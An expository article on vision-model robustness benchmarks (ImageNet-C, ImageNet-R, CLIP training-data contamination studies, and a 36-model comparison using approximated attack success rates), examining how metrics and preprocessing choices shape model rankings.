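| Network | Clean error | Average error on ImageNet-C | mCE | Relative mCE | Approximated ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 78.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63 |
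| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 70.2 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 59 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 66.9 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 53 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 61.0 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 49 |

ResNet-50 has a better mCE than ResNet-18 but a slightly worse relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from the relative scores that robustness itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the gains in mCE mostly reflected better clean accuracy.

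That conclusion depends on counting lost percentage points. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of clean photographs correctly, so it has fewer correct answers to lose. As a share of those answers, its loss is the largest of the four, and the losses fall steadily but modestly from 63% to 49%. Both ways of counting are valid, but someone who compares a relative mCE from one paper with an approximated ASR from another could easily mistake the direction of the trend.

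Some of the larger networks of the time improved even by the relative measure. ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%. DenseNet-121 had a lower mCE than ResNet-50 (73.4% against 76.7%) despite a higher clean error.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that filtering noise out of images before passing them to ResNet-50 worked less well, raising its mCE to 82.1%. They suspect that the filter also removed subtle detail from images that had no noise, which cancelled out the gains on the noisy ones.

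### Files, image sizes and the number of corruptions

Two papers can report different ImageNet-C scores for what seems to be the same model. According to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms' copy of the instructions for the benchmark's official code, *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, an ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% in the original results and 80.6% in a paper by Lopes and colleagues. Their training method reached 74.3%, an improvement of 6.3 points over their own baseline but only 2.4 over the official one. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) cites Lopes and colleagues' observation that researchers have used slightly different procedures for ImageNet-C. It reports a plain average error alongside the mCE, which at least removes any doubt about the AlexNet figures.

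Downloaded ImageNet-C images can differ from ones the tester computes, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved theirs as lightly compressed JPEG files. Every noisy picture in the download therefore also has some JPEG damage. JPEG compression works largely by discarding fine detail, so it probably removes some of the noise too. The project's instructions strongly recommend the downloaded files so that everyone tests on identical images.

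Testers can instead run the corruption programs during the test, for instance with the Python package *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* on PyPI, which corrupts pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, computed all their corruptions this way and warn that it can change results, especially for corruptions with very fine patterns. Their ordinary ResNet-50 had an average error of 58.1%, about three percentage points below the 61.0% in the table above. They also trained the network themselves, so computing the corruptions during the test explains at most part of the gap.

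The order of shrinking and corrupting also matters. If a tester adds severity-5 noise to a photograph 448 pixels wide and then shrinks it to 224, each new pixel is roughly the average of four old ones. This halves the noise from 97 brightness levels to about 48, which is almost exactly severity 3. Shrinking the photograph before adding the noise keeps the full severity 5. The maintainers of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, had to correct the order of cropping and resizing in their version of ImageNet-C, along with the file encoding.

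Unnecessary resizing can change which model ranks first. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models, used to enlarge the saved images from 224 to 256 pixels and then crop them to the central 224. This discarded about 23% of each image and smoothed the rest. When the maintainers removed the step in May 2022, the top two entries changed order, according to Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*.

Severity levels aren't comparable across image sizes either. For CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images, the code in YAMLE uses a noise strength of 0.10 at severity 5, which falls between severities 1 and 2 for full-sized ImageNet images.

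Researchers count either 15 or 19 corruptions in ImageNet-C, depending on whether they include the four extra ones. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) include them in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, which gives 19 corruptions and 95 test sets. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also use 19 in *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark for methods that edit a model's internal representation of an image. The choice hardly matters for AlexNet, whose average error is 78.9% on the main 15 and 78.1% on all 19. It matters more for a model whose developers used the extra four for tuning, as Hendrycks and Dietterich intended, because the 19-corruption score then includes images used to tune the model.

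### Can people still recognise the objects at severity 5?

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing" and say that people are not confused by snow, blur or pixelation. But they report no test in which people classified the severity-5 images, and no check like that of Stimberg and colleagues, who looked at 50 examples of each obfuscation and chose milder settings if more than two were unrecognisable.

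The settings suggest that the answer differs between corruptions. Increased brightness at severity 5 washes out the picture, but most people could probably still name what it shows. The contrast program leaves only about 13 brightness levels between what used to be black and white. The shapes are mostly still there, but a person might have to turn up the screen's contrast to see them, whereas a model could learn to rescale the values. Heavy noise or blur destroys information, so a person might well see that an animal is a fox but not which kind.

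Dropping severity 5 would therefore remove many fair images along with the unfair ones. A human test for each corruption would be better, even a small one like the six-person test of the hexagon mask.

The problem also grows as models improve. Each severity supplies a fifth of the images, so if people could not name the object in 20% of the severity-5 images, 4% of the suite could not be scored fairly. Those images could account for about 7% of the mistakes made by ResNet-50, which has an average error of 61%, but a fifth of the mistakes made by a model with an average error of 20%.

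### How much of the progress carries over to other corruptions

Researchers have improved ResNet-50's score a great deal by changing only how they train it. On the project's leaderboard, scores run from 76.7% for ordinary training down to 53.6% for a combination of two methods, DeepAugment and AugMix. Both are forms of data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures so that the network sees more variety. The leaderboard is a poor guide to the best models of 2025 and 2026 because it lists only ResNet-50 networks, leaving out larger networks and newer designs, and its maintainers last changed the project in August 2022. The ImageNet-C results for the 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, given later, are more recent.

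Developers usually leave the exact ImageNet-C corruptions out of their augmentations to keep the test fair. Mintun and colleagues doubted that this was enough, since an augmentation can closely resemble a corruption without using the same code. For instance, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something close to motion blur.

They first tested the idea on CIFAR-10, where training is cheap. They took nine simple alterations, five geometric and four of colour, and trained networks with all 512 possible subsets. Then they measured how closely each set of augmentations resembled each of the 15 corruptions. For any alteration $t$, they recorded how much it shifted the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, averaged over 100 pictures. Call this average shift $f(t)$. The distance between a set of augmentations and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's typical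 shift, $\bar{f}_c$, to the nearest of 100,000 random augmentations $a$ from the set $A$:

$$d(A, c) = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \bar{f}_c \right\rVert$$

The researchers used the nearest example because a network seems to need only a few similar pictures. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low unless almost none of the training pictures contained it.

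The network usually made fewer errors on a corruption when the augmentations were closer to it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35), so this distance does not fully explain the errors.

If the gains come from resemblance, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To check, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions for ImageNet, including sparkles, checkerboards and concentric waves. They kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C by a related distance measure, and chose severities that made the new set about as hard as the old one for an ordinary ResNet-50. They fixed the selection method before looking at any augmentation method's results. The table gives average errors for ResNet-50 networks in per cent,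 and gains over ordinary training in percentage points.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
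| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its advantage. Patch Gaussian, which adds square patches of Gaussian noise to the training pictures, was level with AugMix on ImageNet-C and more than four points behind it on the new set. AugMix mixes several kinds of simple alteration, so it has a better chance of resembling something unfamiliar. The combination at the top of the leaderboard stayed in first place but kept only a little over half of its gain. (ANT, DeepAugment and the combination are single networks that other researchers had trained with different settings, so small differences between them and the rest mean little.)

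The losses in the table are more likely to come from the augmentations' resemblance to ImageNet-C than from the new set being harder. Mintun and colleagues tested five other networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation, and found no consistent decline. A small vision transformer's error fell from 44.5% on ImageNet-C to 41.1% on the new set, while the error of a ResNeXt trained on weakly labelled images rose from 38.1% to 39.2%. Resemblance could also matter for models trained on huge collections of web images, which may already include similar damage. This suspicion later led to LAION-C.

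The size of the remaining gains depends heavily on which ten corruptions are in the new set. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have errors of 57.2% and 57.3%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. It is also doubtful that this type of noise belongs in the set, because it is conceptually similar to impulse noise. Mintun and colleagues suggest that their distance measure may have failed in this case.

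They recommend treating corruptions like any other data in machine learning, with some kinds for development and clearly different kinds for the final test. They consider ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, which include speckle noise and Gaussian blur, too similar to the main 15 to meet this standard. A developer who tunes on those four could see steady progress and still have a model that fails on a different kind of corruption, such as sparkles.

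## ImageNet-R: paintings, sketches and sculptures of familiar objects

ImageNet-R is a test set of 30,000 images that show renditions of familiar objects rather than ordinary photographs of the real objects. The R stands for "renditions", which include paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, sculptures, plush toys and images from video games. Artists and toymakers created these variations, rather than a program that alters photographs.

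Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) introduced the suite in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They posted a first version in 2020 and presented an extended one at a computer vision conference the following year.

ImageNet-R covers 200 of the thousand ImageNet classes, with an average of 150 pictures per class. The classes include 31 dog breeds but only one fox, the red fox. The copy in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue keeps the label numbers of the full ImageNet task, so a tester can let a model choose among all thousand classes or only the 200. The second option is easier because the model can't label a painted red fox as a grey fox.

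### Who chose the pictures

ImageNet contains few renditions because its labelling instructions specified "photos only, no painting, no drawings". The ImageNet-R researchers collected these excluded kinds of images, mainly from Flickr, using queries such as "graffiti", "origami" and "plastic objects". Amazon Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results, and graduate students then filtered them again by hand. The researchers also added line drawings from an earlier collection, leaving out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a badly collected "pirate ship" class.

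This gives some assurance that people can recognise the objects, but it differs from the six-person test of the hexagon mask because confirming that a picture shows a red fox is easier than naming the animal without a hint. The researchers cite older experiments in which people recognised scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs, but report no human accuracy for ImageNet-R.

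According to TensorFlow's catalogue, however, the makers kept only images that ResNet-50 networks failed to classify. If that were true, comparisons between models would be unfair, because the suite would penalise ResNet-50, and probably its close relatives, more than other networks.

The catalogue is almost certainly wrong. The paper describes no such step in collecting the images, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 36.1% of them correctly, which would be very unlikely if they had been chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. The description fits ImageNet-A, another test set that several of the same researchers made. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes how they deleted every candidate image that their ResNet-50 networks classified correctly. ResNet-50's accuracy on the remaining images is only 2.2%. The two sets are easy to mix up because ImageNet-A also has 200 classes,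 chosen so that confusing any two of them would be a glaring error.

Nothing suggests that model errors influenced the choice of ImageNet-R's classes either. ResNet-50 gets only 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these classes wrong, compared with 23.9% across all thousand. (Part of that difference probably comes from having fewer names to choose from.)

### What survives in a painted fox

A photograph of a fox shows fine fur texture, orange and white patches, and often grass or snow. A pencil sketch keeps little except the outline and perhaps the eyes. A plush fox keeps the colours but has synthetic fur and the wrong proportions, while a bronze fox has the right proportions but only one colour. Most of these share a rough shape and an arrangement of parts, such as pointed ears, a narrow muzzle and a thick tail. A model that handles all of them has to rely mainly on these shared features,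 which is why the researchers describe ImageNet-R as emphasising shape over texture.

The emphasis is only approximate, because some renditions keep a lot of natural texture. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 1,000 ImageNet-R pictures by hand. They counted a picture as natural if it preserved fine texture and as a rendition if the texture was simplified or flat. They labelled 859 as renditions, 22 as natural and 119 as ambiguous, including tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back.

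They also trained a program to make the same distinction, and it labelled 9.75% of ImageNet-R as natural. They conclude from such figures that at least 5% of the suite belongs to the wrong category. The hand count of 2.2% is probably more accurate, which would mean fewer pictures are in the wrong category than they conclude, although one in eight is still hard to classify.

### No clean originals

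Every masked or corrupted picture has an original. Zimmerli and colleagues applied each mask to the complete ImageNet validation set, so they could check whether a model recognised the object in a picture without the mask. If the model recognised it in the original but not in the masked version, the mask caused the failure.

A painted fox can't be checked this way, because the painter chose the pose, viewing angle, background and degree of simplification as well as the paint. If a model misclassifies a cartoon fox that stands on two legs and wears a coat, it may have trouble with flat colours, or it may be just as likely to misclassify a photograph of a fox in the same position. Some labels also become harder to assign. ImageNet-R has separate classes for toy and standard poodles, which differ mainly in size, and a poodle drawn on a blank page gives little indication of size.

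Write $P$ for a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and $R$ for its accuracy on the renditions. Let $P'$ be its accuracy on an imaginary set of photographs with the same poses, backgrounds and label difficulties as the renditions. Then

$$P - R = (P - P') + (P' - R)$$

The first bracket is the loss from different content and harder labels, and the second is the loss from style alone. For ResNet-50, $P$ is 92.1% and $R$ is 36.1%, so the total loss is 56 percentage points. Style would account for 46 of those points if $P'$ were 82%, but only 36 if it were 72%. Nobody can measure $P'$, because the matching photographs don't exist. Accuracy on ImageNet-200, the set of ordinary photographs usually substituted for them, gives only $P$.

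Comparing two models on the same pictures helps a little, since both face the same odd poses and hard labels, but one may cope with odd poses better than the other. ImageNet-R also has no equivalent of opacity or severity, so a tester cannot start with a slightly painted fox and watch where a model begins to fail. (Some later suites generate style changes of adjustable strength.)

### Methods that help on some shifts but not others

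Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-R to test competing ideas about what makes image classifiers robust. Some researchers recommended larger networks or more training data, and others data augmentation. Sceptics argued that augmentation improves results on computed corruptions but not on naturally occurring changes.

To cover several kinds of change, the researchers also used ImageNet-C, a set of real blurry photographs and two datasets with different tasks. In StreetView StoreFronts, a network is trained to recognise 20 types of business from storefronts in North America, then tested on storefronts elsewhere, such as in France. In DeepFashion Remixed, it must identify the types of clothing in a picture despite changes in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden.

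The table shows the effect of changing how ResNet-50 was trained or replacing it with a deeper network. Lower is better except in the last column, which gives an average precision score. A dash means that no result was reported.

| Training method or network | ImageNet-R, % error | ImageNet-C, mCE | Blurry photographs, % error | French storefronts, % error | Clothing, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
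| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 76.7 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| Ten times the labelled data | 62.8 | 65.8 | 54.8 | – | 58.3 |
| Speckle noise | 62.1 | 68.3 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 58.5 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 58.9 | 65.3 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 57.8 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 53.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 | – | – |
| Deeper network (ResNet-152) | 58.7 | 69.3 | 54.3 | – | 57.1 |

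Style transfer repaints the training photographs in the style of artworks. DeepAugment passes each photograph through an image-processing network with randomly distorted internal values, which produces odd colours and textures but leaves the object recognisable.

DeepAugment did slightly better than style transfer on ImageNet-R, and combining it with AugMix cut the error by 10.7 points. A variant of DeepAugment that used networks with random weights had an error of 57.6%, about the same as the original, so the augmentation does not have to look like art. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that scrambling texture makes a network rely less on it, which would fit all these results. The gains also count against the sceptical view, since they show computed augmentations helping on real pictures.

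The results on storefronts were very different. An ordinary ResNet-50's error roughly doubled, from 27.2% on familiar North American storefronts to 56.7% on French ones, and style transfer and DeepAugment made it slightly worse. Changing textures presumably helps little when the buildings themselves look different. On the clothing pictures, the methods mostly helped about as much as one would expect from their better scores on familiar pictures.

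The researchers concluded that no method consistently improved robustness, and recommended testing ImageNet models on at least ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The first statement is too strong if taken literally, because AugMix improved the results in every column of the table. But its gains on storefronts and clothing were only 1.3 and 2.2 points, and it also did better on familiar examples of both. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that a large gain on one kind of change is a poor predictor of the gain on another.

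More training data is the clearest example. Giving ResNet-50 ten times as many labelled images improved its mCE on ImageNet-C by 10.9 points but its error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1. Yet when the researchers tested a larger network, ResNeXt-101, that had first learned from about a billion Instagram pictures and their hashtags, its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% without them. (The paper calls this an improvement of 37.5%, but the difference is 33.3 points.)

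A general increase in robustness doesn't explain such a large gain. On ImageNet-C, the Instagram network did worse than a ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix (51.7% mCE against 44.5%), but on ImageNet-R its error was about half as high. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that people post a lot of art on Instagram. They warn that they cannot tell whether ImageNet-R's kinds of pictures were new to this network without looking at its training images.

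### Near-copies in the training data

The same doubt applies to CLIP and other models trained on web images. If the training data included millions of captioned paintings and cartoons, a high score on ImageNet-R may show only that the model has learned how such pictures look. The same score from a network trained only on photographs would show that it can recognise objects in an unfamiliar form.

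In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the most direct version of this objection, that the training data contains pictures very similar to the test pictures. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images on which other researchers have trained copies of CLIP. They measured how similar two pictures are by comparing their CLIP embeddings, which reflect both content and style.

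For 88% of the ImageNet-R pictures, the most similar training picture was in LAION-400M rather than the ImageNet training set. But only 297 of the 30,000 pictures, or 1%, had a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, so memorising all of those would raise a model's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

They then removed the similar pictures and trained CLIP again from scratch. To save computing time, they started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images and few duplicates, and added the ImageNet training photographs. Write $s(t,x)$ for the similarity between a test picture $t$ and a training picture $x$. They removed $x$ if, for any test picture $t$,

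$$s(t,x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z)$$

For example, if the ImageNet photograph most similar to a painted fox has a similarity of 0.6, every web picture whose similarity to the painting is above 0.6 has to be removed. Afterwards, no test picture has a closer match in the web data than in ImageNet.

| Training data | Web images removed, millions | ImageNet photographs, % correct | ImageNet-R, % correct |
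|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP on web images and ImageNet | – | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Same, without images too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 69.5 |
| Same, without images too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 67.9 |
| ResNet-101 on ImageNet only | – | 77.2 | 39.8 |

Removing the similar images lowered CLIP's ImageNet-R score by 3.4 points, or 5.0 points with the stricter removal. CLIP's original lead over ResNet-101 was 33 points, so very similar images account for roughly 10% to 15% of that lead. This is a rough estimate because the two networks also differ in design and training. The similarity measure relies on a CLIP model and may have missed some similar pictures, but a much larger CLIP model ranked the ImageNet-R pictures by similarity in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90).

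So most of CLIP's advantage does not come from near-copies of the test pictures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say explicitly that they did not measure how well CLIP would do without having seen any renditions. For example, a watercolour of a wolf may be less similar to a watercolour fox in the test set than an ordinary photograph of a fox is. The rule would then leave the wolf in the training data, and the model could still learn from it how watercolours depict fur.

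### Training CLIP without renditions

Measuring how much those remaining renditions matter requires removing all of them, whatever they show. In the 2024 work, Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the whole collection. They set the thresholds strictly enough that about 98% of the pictures a classifier selected from a validation set were of the intended type.

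At least 7.9% of the 200 million web images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of the ImageNet training set. After the stricter removal, the data from the 2023 experiment still contained at least 6.4% renditions, or about 12 million pictures, so CLIP still had many renditions to learn from.

The researchers built LAION-Natural, with 57 million natural pictures, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions, from the sorted images. They trained separate CLIP models from scratch on LAION-Natural and on three other sets of the same size: a random sample of the web images, and two versions of LAION-Natural with some pictures replaced by renditions. The next table gives average accuracy on five test sets of ordinary photographs and seven of renditions, including ImageNet-R. For the last column, the researchers used their sorting programs to keep only clear renditions in the rendition test sets.

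| Training set (57 million images each) | Estimated share of renditions | Photographs, % correct | Renditions, % correct | Clear renditions, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | close to 0% | 36.9 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| Random sample | 8–14% | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.6 |
| With 13 million renditions | 23% | 37.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| With 16 million renditions | 28% | 36.9 | 41.5 | 42.1 |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost almost half of its accuracy on renditions but hardly any on photographs. Replacing 13 million natural pictures with renditions fully restored the lost accuracy. Training on the random sample, which contained perhaps 4 to 8 million renditions, worked just as well, so a model seems to need only a modest share of them. Likewise, Mintun and colleagues found that a few training pictures resembling the corruptions were enough to keep errors low.

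The model trained on LAION-Natural also learned something about renditions, since its 17.8% accuracy is far above chance for test sets with about 200 to 1,000 classes. In a further experiment, models trained on more natural pictures needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on them. Natural pictures evidently help a model recognize renditions, but much less than other renditions do.

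The strict sorting programs set aside 64% of the web images as ambiguous, so LAION-Natural also lacks many mixed pictures, such as photographs with drawings in them. Losing these pictures may have caused some of the original drop in accuracy, even though adding renditions was enough to restore it.

The researchers also did not control which objects appear in each set. This could matter, because Udandarao et al. (2024), in *Pre-Training Concept Frequency Is Predictive of CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, found that CLIP's accuracy on a concept rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training examples. If filtering had removed most of the foxes, the model would do badly on painted foxes for that reason alone. But it would probably do badly on photographs of foxes too, and overall accuracy on photographs barely changed.

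Mayilvahanan and colleagues present the 2024 result as a challenge to their 2023 conclusion, but the measurements are compatible. A model can correctly classify a painted fox without having seen that painting or one very like it, and still depend heavily on having seen other paintings. The 2024 experiment undermines the reading of the 2023 result as evidence that CLIP can generalize to a style it has never seen.

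An ImageNet-R score therefore means different things for different models. ResNet-50's training set was about 1% renditions, and the researchers found that filtering ImageNet down to natural pictures made no significant difference to such networks, so its score measures how well knowledge of photographs carries over to art. CLIP's score partly measures how well it recognizes kinds of pictures it saw in training. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to sort cartoons, since a model that learned cartoons from the web is still good at them. But CLIP's score probably overestimates how well it would handle a visual style that is rare online.

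It is less certain how far this applies to the largest models. The 2024 experiments used one small CLIP design and at most 57 million training images, while OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million. The relative loss from removing renditions stayed about the same as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expect it to persist at larger sizes. They also expect other kinds of model to behave similarly, because earlier work traced CLIP's robustness mainly to its data, and much less to its captions or training method. If so, self-supervised models such as DINOv2 should also depend on renditions, but the experiments did not test any self-supervised models.

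## Comparing attack success rates across 36 models

The experiments described so far mostly tested different models on different suites, so a result on masks is hard to compare with a result on paintings. Zimmerli and colleagues tested the same 36 models on every suite. The smallest, a classifier from the YOLO family, has 20 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the largest, PaliGemma, has 2.9 billion. Their training sets range from the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to a reported 22 billion images.

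The upper figure is probably too high. It is for WebLI, the web dataset used to train SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two families of image-text models from Google that work much like CLIP. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko et al., 2025) describes WebLI as 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. The upper figure seems to be the sum of these two numbers.

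The study groups its alterations into six categories. The table gives the average ASR over all 36 models and the averages of the best and worst model in each category.

| Category | Versions | Basis of the ASR | Mean ASR, % | Best and worst model, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour changes | 4 | Same images, one by one | 8.0 | 1.9 and 21.4 |
| Circle masks | 4 opacities | Same images, one by one | 49.0 | 9.5 and 90.4 |
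| Polygon masks | 7 | Same images, one by one | 45.2 | 8.1 and 89.1 |
| Objects on new backgrounds | 3 | Same images, one by one | 23.0 | 10.7 and 60.5 |
| ImageNet-C | 5 severities | Approximated from accuracies | 26.2 | 9.6 and 56.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 1 | Approximated, with different clean images | 27.1 | 4.0 and 76.3 |

The colour changes alter hue, saturation, contrast or brightness by a random amount for each photograph. Hue can shift by up to half the colour circle, so the red fox may turn green or blue.

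For the new backgrounds, the researchers used an object detector to cut the main object out of ImageNet photographs, then checked the results by hand for 120 classes, which gave 3,378 good cut-outs. They dropped objects that filled less than 1% or more than 60% of the picture and pasted the remaining 2,055 onto plain black or two kinds of computer-generated cloudy texture. Each object keeps its original size and position, so a model that fails here was probably relying on the original background, such as the grass or snow around a fox.

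For each severity level of ImageNet-C, Zimmerli and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of the 950,000 images across all 19 corruptions, including the four extra ones.

The paper gives no error bars for individual models' ASRs, but the sampling error from the choice of images is small. A typical model classifies about 40,000 of the validation photographs correctly, so the standard error of a mask ASR is at most about 0.25 percentage points. For each set of cut-outs, it is about one point. Retraining the same models could also change the scores, by an unknown amount.

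### How far the approximated ASR is off

For masks, colour changes and new backgrounds, the researchers checked each image before and after the change. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R they used only two accuracies:

$$\text{approximated ASR} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{altered accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

This misses some failures because altering an image occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one, which raises accuracy on the altered images and offsets those failures.

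Write $a$ for clean accuracy, $s$ for the exact ASR, and $g$ for the share of initially wrong images that become right. The altered accuracy then has two parts, the correct answers that survive and the wrong answers that turn right:

$$\text{altered accuracy} = a(1-s) + (1-a)g$$

Putting this into the approximation gives

$$\text{approximated ASR} = \frac{a - a(1-s) - (1-a)g}{a} = s - \frac{g(1-a)}{a}$$

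The approximation is therefore too low by $g(1-a)/a$. In the earlier example, a model classified 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly. Under a mask, it misclassified 200 of those 800 and correctly classified 30 of the other 200. Its exact ASR is 25%. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 63%, so its approximate ASR is 21.25%. The formula gives the difference of 3.75 percentage points as 0.15 × 0.2 / 0.8.

The error is larger for weaker models, which have more wrong answers that could become correct and fewer correct answers to divide by. The table shows this for five of the 36 models, assuming that 5% or 10% of wrong answers become correct.

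| Model | Clean accuracy, % | Too low by, if $g$ = 5% | Too low by, if $g$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-MAE | 52.3 | 4.6 points | 9.1 points |
| CLIP-ViT-B-32 (OpenAI) | 59.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| CLIP-ViT-L-14 (full MetaCLIP data) | 74.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B-16-224 | 80.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| DINOv2-G | 86.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Zimmerli and colleagues measured the error directly on the alterations for which they had both numbers. The approximation was too low by 3.09 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points, over 684 combinations of model and alteration. (That corresponds to 19 alterations per model, although the paper's results list only 18 with exact ASRs.)

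The average of $(1-a)/a$ over the 36 clean accuracies is about 0.31, so a mean error of 3.09 points suggests that $g$ is around 10%. If $g$ were exactly 10% for every model and alteration, differences in clean accuracy alone would give the errors a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, close to the measured 1.93. But $g$ must vary, because under the harshest masks some models get nearly everything wrong, so hardly any wrong answers can turn right.

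The researchers conclude that the approximation still ranks models consistently. This is reasonable for models that are far apart, since the averages on ImageNet-C run from 9.6% to 56.9%. It doesn't hold for models with similar scores, and the paper gives no rank correlation between exact and approximated scores to show how much the ranking changes. On ImageNet-C, the MetaCLIP model in the table has an approximated attack success rate of 24.9% and ViT-B-16-224 has 25.1%. If more than about 2% of wrong answers become right for both models, the exact scores put them in the opposite order.

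*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to compare 326 models. It divides accuracy on altered images by clean accuracy, which gives one minus the approximated ASR. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, also uses this measure and calls it independent of absolute performance. That is not quite true, at least for classifiers, because the formula shows that the error depends on clean accuracy. *Robust Onion* itself reports a linear relationship between its models' accuracy and their relative robustness.

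An exact ASR was possible in principle for ImageNet-C because Hendrycks and Dietterich made every corrupted image from a validation photograph. Matching each image with its original would have removed the error.

### Different photographs as the clean set for ImageNet-R

For ImageNet-R, Zimmerli and colleagues used ImageNet-200, the ordinary validation photographs of the same 200 classes, as the clean set. They restricted the models' predictions to those classes on both sets.

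The measured error of 3.09 points doesn't include the effect of ImageNet-R's different poses, backgrounds and labels, because it comes entirely from alterations with the same picture before and after. ResNet50 classified 93.8% of the ImageNet-200 photographs correctly and has an ASR of 56.5% on ImageNet-R, so it got about 40.8% of the renditions right. If it would have scored only 83.8% on photographs with the same poses and backgrounds as the renditions, the ASR for style alone would be 51.3%.

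For the best models, such a correction could be larger than the ASR itself. SigLIP2-SO400, the larger of the two SigLIP 2 models in the study, went from 90.0% on photographs to about 86.4% on renditions, an ASR of 4.0%. If the unusual poses and backgrounds lowered its accuracy by more than 3.6 points, its ASR for style would be negative. An approximated ASR can be negative, unlike an exact one, which counts only losses. A value near zero therefore doesn't mean that the model fails on almost no renditions, and SigLIP2-SO400 still got about one in seven wrong.

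### A better ASR with fewer correct answers

Multiplying clean accuracy by one minus the approximated ASR gives the accuracy on the altered images. This makes it easy to find models that look better by one measure and worse by the other.

| Suite | Model | Clean accuracy, % | Approximated ASR, % | Accuracy on altered images, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | CLIP-ViT-L-14 (full MetaCLIP data) | 74.2 | 24.9 | 55.7 |
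| ImageNet-C | ViT-B-16-224 | 80.3 | 25.1 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet-R | SigLIP2-SO400 | 90.0 | 4.0 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet-R | SigLIP-SO400 | 96.3 | 5.1 | 91.4 |

On ImageNet-C, the two models lose almost the same share of their correct answers, but ViT-B-16-224's accuracy is over four percentage points higher. On ImageNet-R, SigLIP2-SO400 has the best ASR of all 36 models but ranks only about seventh by accuracy.

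SigLIP2-SO400's low clean accuracy is suspicious. Zimmerli and colleagues measured 74.1% on the full ImageNet task, while Tschannen and colleagues report 84.1% for the same model size and resolution. The smaller SigLIP 2 model is also 9 points below its published accuracy. The two older SigLIP models are only 2 to 3 points below theirs, about the gap that less carefully chosen text templates might cause.

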